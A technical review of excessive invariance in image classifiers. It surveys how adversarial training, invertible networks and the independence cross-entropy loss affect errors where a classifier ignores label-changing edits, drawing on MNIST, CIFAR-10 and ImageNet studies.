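# Training objectives that penalize excessive invariance in classifiers

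## Excessive invariance and how it is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might sort photographs by kind of animal, or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. It should ignore some differences between inputs and react to others. A good digit classifier gives the same answer for a handwritten "3" when the pen is thicker or the page tilts a little. Excessive invariance means that a classifier also ignores changes that turn the input into a member of a different class.

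The usual illustration uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed 20 of the 784 pixels in an image of a "3" so that people read it as a "5". Excessively invariant classifiers, including some that had been made robust to small changes in the image, still output "3".

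Most research on how classifiers can be fooled studies the opposite failure, in which a change too small for people to notice changes the classifier's answer. Since 2018, a smaller body of work has tried to remove excessive invariance through training, using new loss functions, altered training data, or training examples whose label has changed. Most of these experiments used MNIST or small models, and most predate 2025.

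### Two kinds of error

To judge whether a classifier is wrong about an edited image, we need to know the image's true label after the edit. The literature calls the source of this label the oracle. It is formally a function O that gives every input its true label, though in practice it is a group of people who label the images. Tramèr and colleagues also let the oracle output ⊥ for inputs that nobody could label, such as a grey smear.

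Let f be the classifier and x an input that it gets right, so that f(x) = O(x). Let x* be an edited version of x, no further from it than some limit ε. Two things can go wrong:

- A sensitivity error: O(x*) = O(x), but f(x*) ≠ f(x). The true label stayed the same and the prediction changed.
- An invariance error: O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥, but f(x*) = f(x). The true label changed to another class and the prediction stayed.

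The limit ε keeps the term from covering ordinary mistakes. Without it, any "8" that the classifier mistakes for a "3" would count as an edited version of every "3". Researchers measure the distance in several ways. The l0 distance is the number of changed pixels. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance over all pixels.

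Measuring invariance errors takes more work than measuring sensitivity errors because it requires an oracle. Studies of sensitivity errors mostly do without one by choosing ε small enough that the true label presumably cannot change, then counting every changed prediction as an error. For an invariance error, the edit has to change the true label, and people have to confirm that it did.

### Why cross-entropy leaves features unused

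Neural classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy. For each training image, the network assigns a probability to every class, and the loss is −log2 p, where p is the probability assigned to the true class. The loss is 1 bit when p is 1/2, 3.32 bits when p is 1/10 (uniform guessing among ten digits), and about 0.01 bits when p is 0.99.

Mutual information measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A label y drawn evenly from ten classes carries log2 10 = 3.32 bits of uncertainty, written H(y). Let z be the network's class scores and H(y|z) the uncertainty that remains once z is known. Then

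I(y; z) = H(y) − H(y|z).

The average cross-entropy is never less than H(y|z), so I(y; z) is at least 3.32 bits minus the average loss. Lowering the loss therefore raises this lower bound on the information that the scores contain about the label. At zero loss the scores contain all 3.32 bits, and training cannot reduce the loss further.

But an image often carries those 3.32 bits in several features. Suppose each digit in MNIST had its own colour. Colour alone would carry 3.32 bits about the label, as would shape, and the two together would carry no more. A network that computed only the colour would reach zero loss. If a red "3" were redrawn as a red "5", this network would still output "3". Training would not penalize this mistake because the training set would contain no red "5".

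Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, made the general argument with the chain rule of mutual information. Let r be everything in the image that the scores leave out, so that z and r together determine the image x. Then

I(y; x) = I(y; z) + I(y; r | z).

Ordinary training raises I(y; z). Once it reaches 3.32 bits, z contains all the information in the label, so I(y; r | z) must be zero. But I(y; r), the information about the label in the discarded part, can still be anything up to 3.32 bits, as with shape in the coloured digits. An attacker can then change r without changing z. Independence cross-entropy, a loss proposed by Jacobsen and colleagues, adds a term that also pushes I(y; r) down.

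The derivation shows that cross-entropy allows a network to stop after learning a few predictive features. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network has done so.

### Adversarial training and the perturbation limit

The main defence against sensitivity errors is adversarial training, and it can make invariance errors worse. Its objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

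where θ stands for the network's parameters, L for the cross-entropy and δ for a perturbation within the limit. A procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum. It starts from a random perturbation, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back whatever exceeds ε, and repeats. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took ten such steps per training image on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The outer minimum then adjusts θ so that the network outputs y for the perturbed image.

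The objective uses y, the label of the original image, for every perturbation δ. The smallest edit that changes the true label of x has size ε*(x). If the perturbation limit ε is larger than ε*(x), some allowed perturbation turns the "3" into a "5", and the objective then rewards the network for classifying that "5" as a "3".

On MNIST, the common l∞ limits of 0.3 and 0.4 leave a lot of room for excessive invariance. At 0.4, a white stroke can fade from 1 to 0.6 while the black background beside it rises from 0 to 0.4, so an old stroke and a new one can end up almost equally grey. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme toy case, a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. It is highly l∞ robust because rounding removes most perturbations. But a "1" and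 a "4" that look plainly different to people can round to the same image, so the classifier cannot tell them apart.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that keeping ε below ε*(x) does not fix this, because pixel distance does not follow meaning. Shifting a "3" sideways by a few pixels moves it further, in pixel distance, than the 20 changes that made it a "5". If ε is small enough to keep changes that alter the label out of training, the network stays exposed to larger changes that are harmless. They also prove that a distance without this conflict would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, since it could be used to label any image by finding the nearest of ten examples, one per class.

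Excessive invariance may not show up in test accuracy, because some features that survive large perturbations, such as the number of bright pixels in an "8", happen to predict the digit well within MNIST.

### Making digits whose label has changed

To test the argument, Tramèr and colleagues needed edits that change an image's correct label but stay within the limits for which classifiers are claimed to be robust. Their program searches for such edits without using a classifier. Given an "8", it takes training images of the other digits and tries each one under rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to six pixels, shears of up to 20% and resizing of up to 50%, on the assumption that none of these changes how people read a digit. It keeps the transformed image closest to the "8", for example a "3".

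The pixels that differ by more than 0.5 between the two images form a candidate edit, but many of these changes are unnecessary. The program therefore groups the pixels into clusters, applies every combination of clusters to the "8", and uses a generative network to score how plausible each result is as a digit of its class. This pruning halves the number of changed pixels on average. The successful edits changed an average of 25.9 pixels.

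The method is simpler for the l∞ distance. The program picks a target digit that suits the source (a "7" or a "4" for a "1") and moves every pixel towards the target as far as the limit allows. One of the researchers also edited 50 random test images by hand in an editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then served as the oracle, each labelling 100 digits, half untouched and half edited. An edit succeeded if at least 70% of the labelers agreed on a label that differed from the original. All labelers agreed on 98 of 100 untouched digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so disagreement over the edited digits comes from the edits.

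The l0 edits succeeded in 55% of cases. The automatic l∞ edits succeeded in 21% of cases at a limit of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, while the hand-made ones succeeded in 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. The 88% result is the most damaging because researchers had published robust classifiers for the 0.4 limit, within which a person using an image editor could turn most digits into something else.

The counts behind the 55% figure are inconsistent. The 2020 paper reports that, of 100 edited images, 55 got a new label, 34 kept the old one and 18 had no consensus, which adds up to 107. The 2019 version of the study gives 55 in its table but 48 in its text, and 48 would bring the total to 100. For the l∞ edits, it gives 21 in the table and 14 in the text. Most likely the smaller numbers follow the 70% rule and the larger ones count every image whose most common answer was a new digit. The comparison with classifiers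 uses the looser criterion.

### How often classifiers agree with people

Human agreement is the share of label-changed inputs on which the classifier gives the same new label that people gave. It is close to one minus the invariance error rate, but the two can differ because a classifier may switch to a third label. The table compares the human agreement that Tramèr and colleagues measured with the same classifiers' accuracy under ordinary sensitivity attacks. ABS ("analysis by synthesis") and the l0 Sparse network, which uses a sparse Fourier transform, are earlier defences by other groups.

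| Classifier | Human agreement, l0 edits | Human agreement, l∞ edits at 0.3 | Human agreement, l∞ edits at 0.4 | Accuracy under sensitivity attack, l0 limit of 25 pixels | Accuracy under sensitivity attack, l∞ limit 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| l0 Sparse | 38% | 19% | 27% | 45% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% | 43% | 8% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% | 63% | 77% |
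| Adversarial training, l∞ limit 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 92% |
| Adversarial training, l2 limit 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% | 40% | 1% |

All six networks score 99% on clean images. The undefended network has the highest human agreement in every column but no resistance to sensitivity attacks. The network trained against l∞ perturbations of 0.3 withstands 92% of these attacks but matches the human label on none of the label-changing edits of the same size. Even the undefended network fails on two thirds of those edits, so adversarial training is not the only cause of excessive invariance.

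The samples are small. The 0.3 column is based on 21 images, so 33% and 14% correspond to seven images and three. The l0 column is more reliable, with 55 images. There the robust classifiers scored 27% to 58%, and the undefended one scored 80%. But the comparison depends a good deal on the choice of undefended network. In the 2019 version, the baseline scored only 54% on the l0 edits, below two of the robust classifiers, whose scores did not change between versions.

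Comparisons within one architecture avoid that difficulty. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with l∞ limits from 0 to 0.4, and human agreement fell as the limit rose. Even limits below 0.1 made networks more prone to invariance errors than an undefended one. A network trained at 0.2 gets only 6% right under a sensitivity attack at 0.3, so its robustness stops near its training limit. Its extra invariance errors, however, persist for edits of 0.3 and more. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained one small convolutional network with and without adversarial training and tested both versions on hand-made digits from the 2020 study. Adversarial training lowered human agreement from 80.0% to 57.9% and clean accuracy from 99.9% to 96.2%.

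A robustness proof can be sound and still guarantee the wrong predictions, because it assumes that the true label never changes within the perturbation limit. One defence came with a proof that at least 87% of MNIST test images keep their correct prediction under any l∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On 100 automatic edits of that size, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time and the human labels 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made edits, its predictions matched the human labels 12% of the time, about the same as guessing.

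Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness, and they expected other tasks to follow as networks improved. This has begun to happen with CIFAR-10. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% accuracy under attack at an l∞ limit of 8/255, the usual one for that data set. Three members of the team, with GPT-4 as a fourth rater, reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the network misclassified and judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. On 39% of those, most of the human raters chose the same new class as the network. The benchmark counts these as sensitivity errors, even though a network could only score on them by making an invariance error. Three raters from one laboratory are a small sample of human judgment, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution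 Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a similar case at the same limit, in which most of a lecture audience took an attacked image of a house for a road, as the network did.

The evidence for larger photographs is only indirect. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently chose different classes, and asked 60 people to pick between the two. Seventeen robust classifiers not used to generate the images matched a given participant's choice 67.3% of the time, while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time. The images are not edits of a labelled original, so this gap does not measure invariance errors, but it suggests that classifiers robust to small perturbations still fall well short of matching the oracle.

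### Distant inputs and small edits

Researchers measure "excessive invariance" in two ways, and one measure can rise while the other falls. In the 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues used the term to mean that inputs with different true labels, however far apart, produce the same activations inside the network or the same class scores. They could produce an image that people would assign to one ImageNet class but that received the same 1,000 class scores from the network as a picture of another class. Tramèr and colleagues used the term to mean that a small edit changes an input's true label but not the classifier's final decision.

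Adversarial training can reduce invariance between distant inputs. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered a source image until its activations in the network's second-to-last layer nearly matched those of a target image. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the altered image still looked like the source, but with an adversarially trained one, the activations came close only when the image had come to resemble the target. Tramèr and colleagues see no contradiction with their own result, because a network can separate distant images well in its inner layers and still output the original label after a 20-pixel edit.

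Even for distant inputs, the improvement depends on where one measures it. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) measured the network's confidence in a class. Their algorithm moves from a source image towards a target in steps perpendicular to the gradient of the loss, which hardly change confidence in the source class, and adds a small correction whenever that confidence drops. Starting from a goose, it produced an image that, to a person, looks like a Scottish terrier, while the network remained highly confident of "goose". This worked on both ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s, although the images for the adversarially trained network sometimes kept faint traces of the source.

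*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) continues the work on distant inputs. It constructs structurally different graphs that produce identical internal activations, and reports that changes to architecture and training reduce this effect in five kinds of graph network. Neither result shows how these networks would handle a small edit that changes the correct answer.

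### Three numbers for every remedy

A classifier that outputs "3" for every image never makes a sensitivity error, because its prediction never changes. But it makes an invariance error whenever someone turns a "3" into another digit, and its clean accuracy on ten balanced classes is 10%. Jacobsen and colleagues use this classifier in a 2019 paper to argue that accuracy, sensitivity and invariance should be reported together.

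Their less trivial example has two classes of points in 500 dimensions, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3. A classifier that computes a point's length from all but ten of the coordinates gets nearly 100% accuracy on test data. If some of the length of a point on the outer sphere is shifted into the ten ignored coordinates, the point stays on the outer sphere but the classifier assigns it to the inner one, which is a sensitivity error. If a point on the inner sphere is given more length in the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, the classifier's output stays the same, which is an invariance error. Sensitivity attacks find no errors on the inner sphere and invariance attacks find none on the outer one, so either test alone would miss the errors on one of the spheres.

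Evaluations of training methods against excessive invariance should therefore report how many invariance errors remain on human-labelled edits, how much clean accuracy remains, and how many sensitivity errors the classifier makes at a stated perturbation limit. Published experiments often omit one of the three. Rauter and colleagues noted in 2023 that an earlier loss function against invariance errors had been published without any figure for sensitivity errors.

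## Invertible networks that expose what a classifier discards

To find out whether a trained classifier has left label information unused, a researcher has to examine the information in the image that the class scores leave out. This is hard with ordinary image classifiers because most of their layers discard information. A pooling layer keeps one value from each small patch, and a ReLU, the usual activation function, turns every negative number into zero. By the last layer, many different images have produced the same activations, so the differences between them can't be recovered from those activations.

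In an invertible network, every layer computes a one-to-one function, so running the layers in reverse recovers the input from the final activations. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) built a classifier called the fully invertible RevNet. Its output contains the class scores and all the information about the input that the scores leave out.

### Layers that run in both directions

The main component is the coupling block. It splits its input into two halves, x1 and x2, copies the first half, and adds a function of the first half to the second:

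y1 = x1
y2 = x2 + t(x1)

The inverse computes t again from the copied half and subtracts it:

x1 = y1
x2 = y2 − t(y1)

Suppose x1 = 3, x2 = 5 and t squares its input. The block outputs 3 and 5 + 9 = 14. To recover x2, the inverse applies t to the 3 again and subtracts the result from 14, which gives 5. Squaring is not invertible, since 3 and −3 have the same square, but the inverse never has to undo t. So t can be an ordinary stack of convolutions and ReLUs. The next block swaps the roles of the two halves, so both change.

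This version is called additive. An affine coupling block also rescales the second half: y2 = x2 · g(s(x1)) + t(x1). Here s is another small network, and g is a function that never outputs zero, usually an exponential or a sigmoid. The inverse subtracts t(y1) and then divides by g(s(y1)).

Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, built a classifier called the RevNet from additive blocks, which save memory during training because most layers' activations can be recomputed from the next layer's instead of stored. But the RevNet still contained pooling and other downsampling layers that lose information. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, replaced those layers with a downsampling step that only rearranges numbers. It cuts each channel of the image into squares of two by two pixels and moves the four values of each square into four separate channels.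 A 28 by 28 digit becomes a 14 by 14 grid with four channels, which is still 784 numbers. *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016) describes the same kind of operation, called squeezing, for generative models.

Experiments with the i-RevNet showed that a network can keep all the information in its input up to its last layer and still classify well. This challenges the common belief that deep networks classify well because they gradually discard irrelevant detail. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one version had a top-1 error of 24.7%, the share of validation images for which its highest-scoring class was wrong. A standard ResNet-50 had the same error with 26 million parameters, against the i-RevNet's 181 million. A smaller i-RevNet, with 29 million parameters and a strictly one-to-one mapping, had an error of 26.7%. The i-RevNet's final step did lose information.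 It averaged the activations over all image positions, applied a ReLU, and computed the 1,000 class scores with a linear layer.

The fully invertible RevNet drops that linear layer. Its function F turns an image of d numbers into d outputs, and C of these, one per class, serve directly as the class scores. Jacobsen and colleagues call them the semantic variables, z_s. The remaining outputs are the nuisance variables, z_n, which do not affect the prediction. For MNIST, d is 784 and C is 10, which leaves 774 nuisance variables. Since z_s and z_n together determine the image, z_n is the discarded part r from the chain rule in the previous section, but here it is a list of numbers that a researcher can read, edit and train on.

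ResNets average their final activations over the image, but averaging is not invertible. The ImageNet version instead applies a discrete cosine transform, which expresses each grid of activations as a weighted sum of waves, and takes the class scores from the lowest frequencies. The lowest-frequency weight is proportional to the grid's average, and the other weights preserve the detail needed to invert the network.

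### Combining the outputs of two images

Jacobsen and colleagues used this split for a test that they call metameric sampling:

1. Run image A forwards and keep its class scores, z_s(A).
2. Run image B forwards and keep its nuisance variables, z_n(B).
3. Join the two and run the network backwards: x_met = F⁻¹(z_s(A), z_n(B)).

The classifier assigns the resulting image exactly the same probability as A for every class. The image is a metamer of A, a term from colour science for lights that differ physically but look the same.

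Each combination of scores and nuisance variables corresponds to exactly one image, so the method always produces an image, and its appearance shows what the scores captured. Suppose the scores come from image A, a "3", and the nuisance variables from image B, a "5". If the scores captured everything that makes a digit a "3", the metamer should be a "3" in the handwriting of the "5", perhaps with its slant and thickness. If the nuisance variables contain the digit's shape, the metamer is a "5" that the network classifies as a "3".

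The mixture might not resemble a natural image, because it would follow the distribution of real images only if z_s and z_n were statistically independent. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore call the method a heuristic.

A metamer that looks like B is an invariance error when compared with A and a sensitivity error when compared with B. Both descriptions fit because metameric sampling sets no limit on the distance from either image. It is therefore at least as important to test whether a separate classifier trained on z_n alone can predict the label as it is to look at the metamers. If it can, z_n contains label information that the network's own prediction does not use.

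### Spheres of radius 1 and 10

The first test was the two-sphere task from the previous section. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced this task with radii of 1 and 1.3. Jacobsen and colleagues trained their network on an easier version, with 100 dimensions and radii of 1 and 10.

A classifier can get a perfect test score on this task while ignoring one of the 100 coordinates. One built by hand computes a point's length from the first 99 coordinates and answers "outer" if the result exceeds 5.5, the midpoint between the radii. On a typical inner point, the squared length of 1 is spread over all 100 coordinates, so the first 99 give a length of about 0.995. On a typical outer point they give about 9.95. The classifier gets a random outer point wrong only if the ignored coordinate is larger than 8.35 in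 absolute value, which means it holds at least about 70% of the squared length. The chance of this is below one in 10^25, so no test set of realistic size will contain such a point.

But changing the last coordinate of an inner point to 9.95 brings its total length to 10. This puts the point on the outer sphere, while the classifier still computes 0.995 and labels it "inner". The same change works for every inner point. Jacobsen and colleagues consider a test set in which all inner points have been moved this way, and accuracy drops to chance. As in the 500-dimensional version, outer points are vulnerable only to sensitivity errors.

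The trained network behaved similarly. After training on 500,000 points, it classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly. A separate three-layer network trained only on the nuisance variables also scored 100%, so these variables were also sufficient to classify the points. In the plane through a data point and its metamer, a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the original classifier's prediction. The classifier trained on the nuisance variables did not make this error.

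Gilmer and colleagues found a related problem in networks without an invertible structure. One of their networks, which squares its hidden activations, has a decision boundary determined by 500 coefficients, one per direction in space. The network classifies perfectly only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.69 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet 325 coefficients were outside that range. The effects of the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small cancel out on nearly every random point. Training on 50 million fresh points brought every coefficient into the range, so more data was enough for this simple task and well-suited network. This is less reassuring for images, where nobody can write down the correct coefficients.

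### Digits and photographs

For networks trained with plain cross-entropy on MNIST and ImageNet, the metamers looked like image B, so Jacobsen and colleagues could attach almost any image content to any set of class scores. Most of the ImageNet metamers looked close to natural photographs, though some had coloured artifacts. The evidence consists of sample images, including a randomly drawn batch. The researchers did not ask a panel of labelers how many of the metamers belonged to B's class, so "almost any" is their own judgment.

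The MNIST network's class scores gave a test error of 0.39%, and a separate classifier trained on the nuisance variables alone gave 0.34%. Fano's inequality converts an error rate into an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty about the label. At 0.34% and ten classes, the limit is about 0.04 bits, so the nuisance variables contain at least 3.28 of the label's 3.32 bits. By the same calculation, the class scores contain at least 3.27. Both therefore contain nearly all the information about the label, as colour and shape did in the coloured digits example.

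Invertible networks are unusual, so Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked a standard pretrained ResNet with 152 layers. Since this network cannot be inverted, they started from one image and adjusted its pixels over 3,000 gradient steps until its 1,000 class scores nearly matched those of another image. The adjusted image again kept its original appearance. Taken alone, this is weaker evidence than the MNIST figures. The search is free to stop close to the starting image, and ordinary adversarial examples already show that a tiny change to an image can produce almost any output, so an ordinary sensitivity error would look the same.

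Later work on standard networks addresses part of this gap. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the images a network confidently assigns to one class are connected. The network stayed confident in the source class along the whole straight line between a source image and an altered image that looks like another class. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* summarizes a 2023 study in which Feather and colleagues constructed images to match the activations of more than a dozen vision networks at successive layers, then asked people to sort them into 16 classes. For the deeper layers, the images looked like noise and people did little better than guess. Adversarial training helped more than the team's other changes, but none eliminated the mismatch with human perception. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports a similar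 pattern at 80% of network depth, where only a set of convolutional networks and groups of adversarially robust networks consistently gave recognizable images. These two studies match inner layers rather than final scores, so they support the general finding but do not repeat the test.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

The architecture reduces accuracy somewhat. The table gives the error rates that Jacobsen and colleagues report for the ImageNet validation set. Top-5 error counts an image as wrong only if the true class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

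| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully invertible RevNet, 48 layers | 29.50% | 11.30% |
| ResNet18 | 30.43% | 10.80% |
| VGG19 | 28.70% | 9.90% |
| i-RevNet, 300 layers | 26.70% | not reported |
| ResNet50 | 24.70% | 7.89% |

Jacobsen and colleagues describe this as roughly on par with the others. That is fair for ResNet18 and VGG19, although ResNet18 has the lower top-5 error. The invertible network makes 4.8 more errors per hundred images than ResNet50, which has a similar number of layers. Some of the 2.8-point gap to the i-RevNet may come from dropping the final linear layer, but the i-RevNet also has six times as many layers, and the table does not show how much each difference contributes. On MNIST the invertible network lost little accuracy, with an error of 0.39% compared with 1.70% for LeNet, an early convolutional network, and 0.21% for the best published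 result at the time.

These experiments show that keeping all the information in an image does not make a classifier use it. The invertible networks trained with cross-entropy showed as much excessive invariance as the sphere and digit tests could detect. But invertibility lets a loss function act directly on the nuisance variables. Independence cross-entropy uses this to remove label information from them, while generative training instead makes the network model the whole image.

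### When the inverse fails numerically

Metameric sampling relies on an exact inverse, but computers round numbers, so the computed inverse is only approximate. If the inverse can stretch distances by a factor of up to L, a rounding error of size δ in the outputs can grow to L·δ in the recovered image. The i-RevNet showed early signs of this problem. Its mapping squeezed most directions in image space so strongly that, for a typical image, 10,000 of about 150,000 directions accounted for 97% of the mapping's response to small changes. Yet its measured reconstruction error on ImageNet images was only about three parts in a million, close to the rounding error.

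Behrmann, Vicol, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, showed that the stability of an invertible block depends on its design. For an additive block, they proved that neither the block nor its inverse can stretch distances by more than 1 + Lip(t), where Lip(t) is the largest factor by which t stretches them. An affine block has no such limit over all inputs, because its inverse divides by g, which can come arbitrarily close to zero.

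Their toy example uses g = 0.1 and t = 0.123456789. Each block multiplies x2 by 0.1 and adds t, so repeated blocks pull every starting value towards 0.13717. For x2 = 1, the distance to that value starts at 0.86 and shrinks tenfold per block. After eight blocks it is smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, so the stored result no longer reliably shows the starting value, even though the inverse still exists mathematically.

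The same thing happened in real classifiers. On CIFAR-10, an additive network reached 89.73% test accuracy with a reconstruction error of 0.043, while an affine network reached 89.07% with an infinite reconstruction error. Test accuracy barely reflected the difference. Behrmann and colleagues point out that nothing in supervised training keeps the inverse stable, whereas the likelihood loss of generative training penalizes strong squeezing. Adding that loss with a weight of 0.00001 reduced the affine network's reconstruction error to 0.0013, with an accuracy of 89.71%. At a weight of 0.001, accuracy fell to 83.28%. A direct penalty on stretching in both directions worked about as well as the smaller weight and added 26% to the training time when applied every tenth step.

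Both repairs act only near the training data. Behrmann and colleagues also trained Glow, a generative network with affine blocks, on CIFAR-10. It reconstructed CIFAR-10 images well but gave infinite errors on 37% of texture photographs and on all random noise images. A Residual Flow, a design with a built-in limit on stretching, never gave infinite errors.

Behrmann and colleagues did not test metameric sampling, but their results are relevant because the sampler feeds the inverse a combination of scores and nuisance variables that no real image produced. Affine networks were least reliable on such outputs. When the researchers drew outputs at random and ran an affine network backwards, some of the resulting images contained undefined pixels. The spheres network used only additive blocks, so its inverse is bounded. The ImageNet network used additive blocks in three stages and affine blocks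 in the fourth, and was trained without a stabilizing loss. Its published metamers look like recognizable photographs, which a broken inverse would be unlikely to produce, though their occasional coloured artifacts could be a sign of milder instability. A simple safeguard is to run each metamer forwards again and compare its class scores with those of A.

Newer invertible models have the same weakness. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) describes an image generator that is exactly invertible in theory but not always in practice. Adding noise to the training images and reducing it to zero over the course of training made the inverse usable again, as long as the computation used 64-bit arithmetic.

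## Independence cross-entropy on MNIST

Jacobsen and colleagues proposed independence cross-entropy (iCE) in 2018 and applied it to an invertible MNIST network with ten class scores and 774 nuisance variables. iCE keeps the usual cross-entropy on the class scores and adds a penalty that grows when a second classifier can predict the digit from the nuisance variables.

### Moving label information into the scores

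The chain rule of mutual information can divide the label information in an image in two orders. Starting with the nuisance variables gives

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n).

The left side depends only on the data and stays at 3.32 bits throughout training. The last term is the information that the scores add for someone who already knows the nuisance variables. If training lowers I(y; z_n) by one bit, this last term must rise by one bit.

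Since an invertible network cannot discard anything, any label information that leaves z_n has to show up in the scores.

In the earlier coloured-digit example, if the scores contain only the colour and the shape stays in z_n, then I(y; z_n) is 3.32 bits and I(y; z_s | z_n) is zero. Cross-entropy is already at its minimum, but penalizing I(y; z_n) moves the shape from the nuisance variables into the scores.

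### The loss, term by term

Mutual information between a label and 774 numbers is hard to compute, so iCE estimates it with a nuisance classifier, a small fully connected network that takes z_n as input and outputs a probability for each digit. Let p(y | z_s) be the probability that the main network assigns to the true digit and q(y | z_n) the probability that the nuisance classifier assigns to it. With θ for the parameters of the invertible network and φ for those of the nuisance classifier, the objective is

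min over θ, max over φ of the average over (x, y) of [ −log2 p(y | z_s) + log2 q(y | z_n) ].

The term −log2 p is the ordinary cross-entropy on the class scores, and log2 q is the negative of the nuisance classifier's cross-entropy. Maximizing over φ therefore trains the nuisance classifier to predict the digit as well as it can. Minimizing over θ adjusts the invertible network so that the nuisance classifier predicts the digit poorly.

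If both classifiers give the true digit a probability of 0.99, the two terms cancel and the loss is zero. This is roughly where ordinary training ends up. If the nuisance classifier can only guess, q is 0.1 and the loss is 0.01 − 3.32 = −3.31 bits. When both classifiers use their inputs as well as possible, the average loss is H(y | z_s) − H(y | z_n), or equivalently I(y; z_n) − I(y; z_s). Lowering it raises the label information in the scores and reduces it in the nuisance variables.

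Jacobsen and colleagues add a third term, which they use to stabilize training and to make the scores and the nuisance variables more independent of each other:

−Σ_k log2 p_k(z_n,k) − log2 |det J|.

Each nuisance variable has its own normal distribution p_k, with a learned mean and variance. J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, and its determinant measures how much the network expands or shrinks volume around x. The term is smallest when the nuisance variables look like independent draws from their normal distributions. Generative networks train with the same kind of likelihood loss.

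The likelihood term is meant to complement the nuisance classifier by lowering an upper bound on I(y; z_n). If the scores determine the digit, the nuisance variables cannot contain more information about the digit than about the scores, so I(y; z_n) ≤ I(z_s; z_n). Jacobsen and colleagues show that the likelihood term, combined with cross-entropy on the scores, reduces I(z_s; z_n), at least in the ideal case where the normal distributions fit. The MNIST comparison adds the nuisance classifier and the likelihood term at the same time, so it does not show how much each contributes.

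### Why a fooled classifier proves little

By the same reasoning as for the class scores, the nuisance classifier gives only a lower bound on the information in z_n:

I(y; z_n) ≥ H(y) − (average cross-entropy of the nuisance classifier).

Training the nuisance classifier raises this bound towards the true value, while training the invertible network lowers it, possibly without changing the true value. When the bound is zero, the true amount of information can be anywhere from 0 to 3.32 bits.

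Suppose z_n contains two numbers, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1 at random, and the class is "even" when they have the same sign and "odd" when they differ. Neither number alone predicts the class. A nuisance classifier that only computes a weighted sum of a and b can do no better than guess, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit and the bound is 1 − 1 = 0. But z_n contains the full 1 bit of information about the label, and a network with one hidden layer could learn to predict the class from a and b.

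A strong nuisance classifier can also lag behind the invertible network. Suppose it recognizes digits well from z_n, and an update to the invertible network swaps the patterns for "3" and "5". The nuisance classifier will confidently label every "3" a "5". Its cross-entropy on those digits is then far above 3.32 bits, so the loss looks excellent, even though z_n still identifies the digit exactly. Training the nuisance classifier further corrects this, but the invertible network keeps changing too. Generative adversarial networks, which also train two networks against each other, have the same problem.

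Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on a tight bound and recommend checking the network after training. One check freezes the invertible network and trains a new nuisance classifier. This removes the lag, but the new classifier's error still gives only a lower bound on the class information in the nuisance variables, since a stronger classifier might extract more. The other check, metameric sampling, combines the scores of one image with the nuisance variables of another and runs the network backwards.

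### Theorem 6 and its assumptions

The theoretical case for iCE is Theorem 6 of the paper, which concerns data that an adversary has altered. Write D for the training distribution and A for the altered one, with subscripts showing which distribution a quantity refers to. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Complete removal: I_D(y; z_n) = 0. Training has removed all label information from the nuisance variables.
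- No new information in the nuisance variables: I_A(y; z_n) ≤ I_D(y; z_n).
- No synergy: I_A(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I_A(y; z_s). Knowing the nuisance variables does not make the scores more informative about the label.

The printed conclusion is that I_A(y; z_s) = I_D(y; x), so that the scores still contain all the label information after the alteration.

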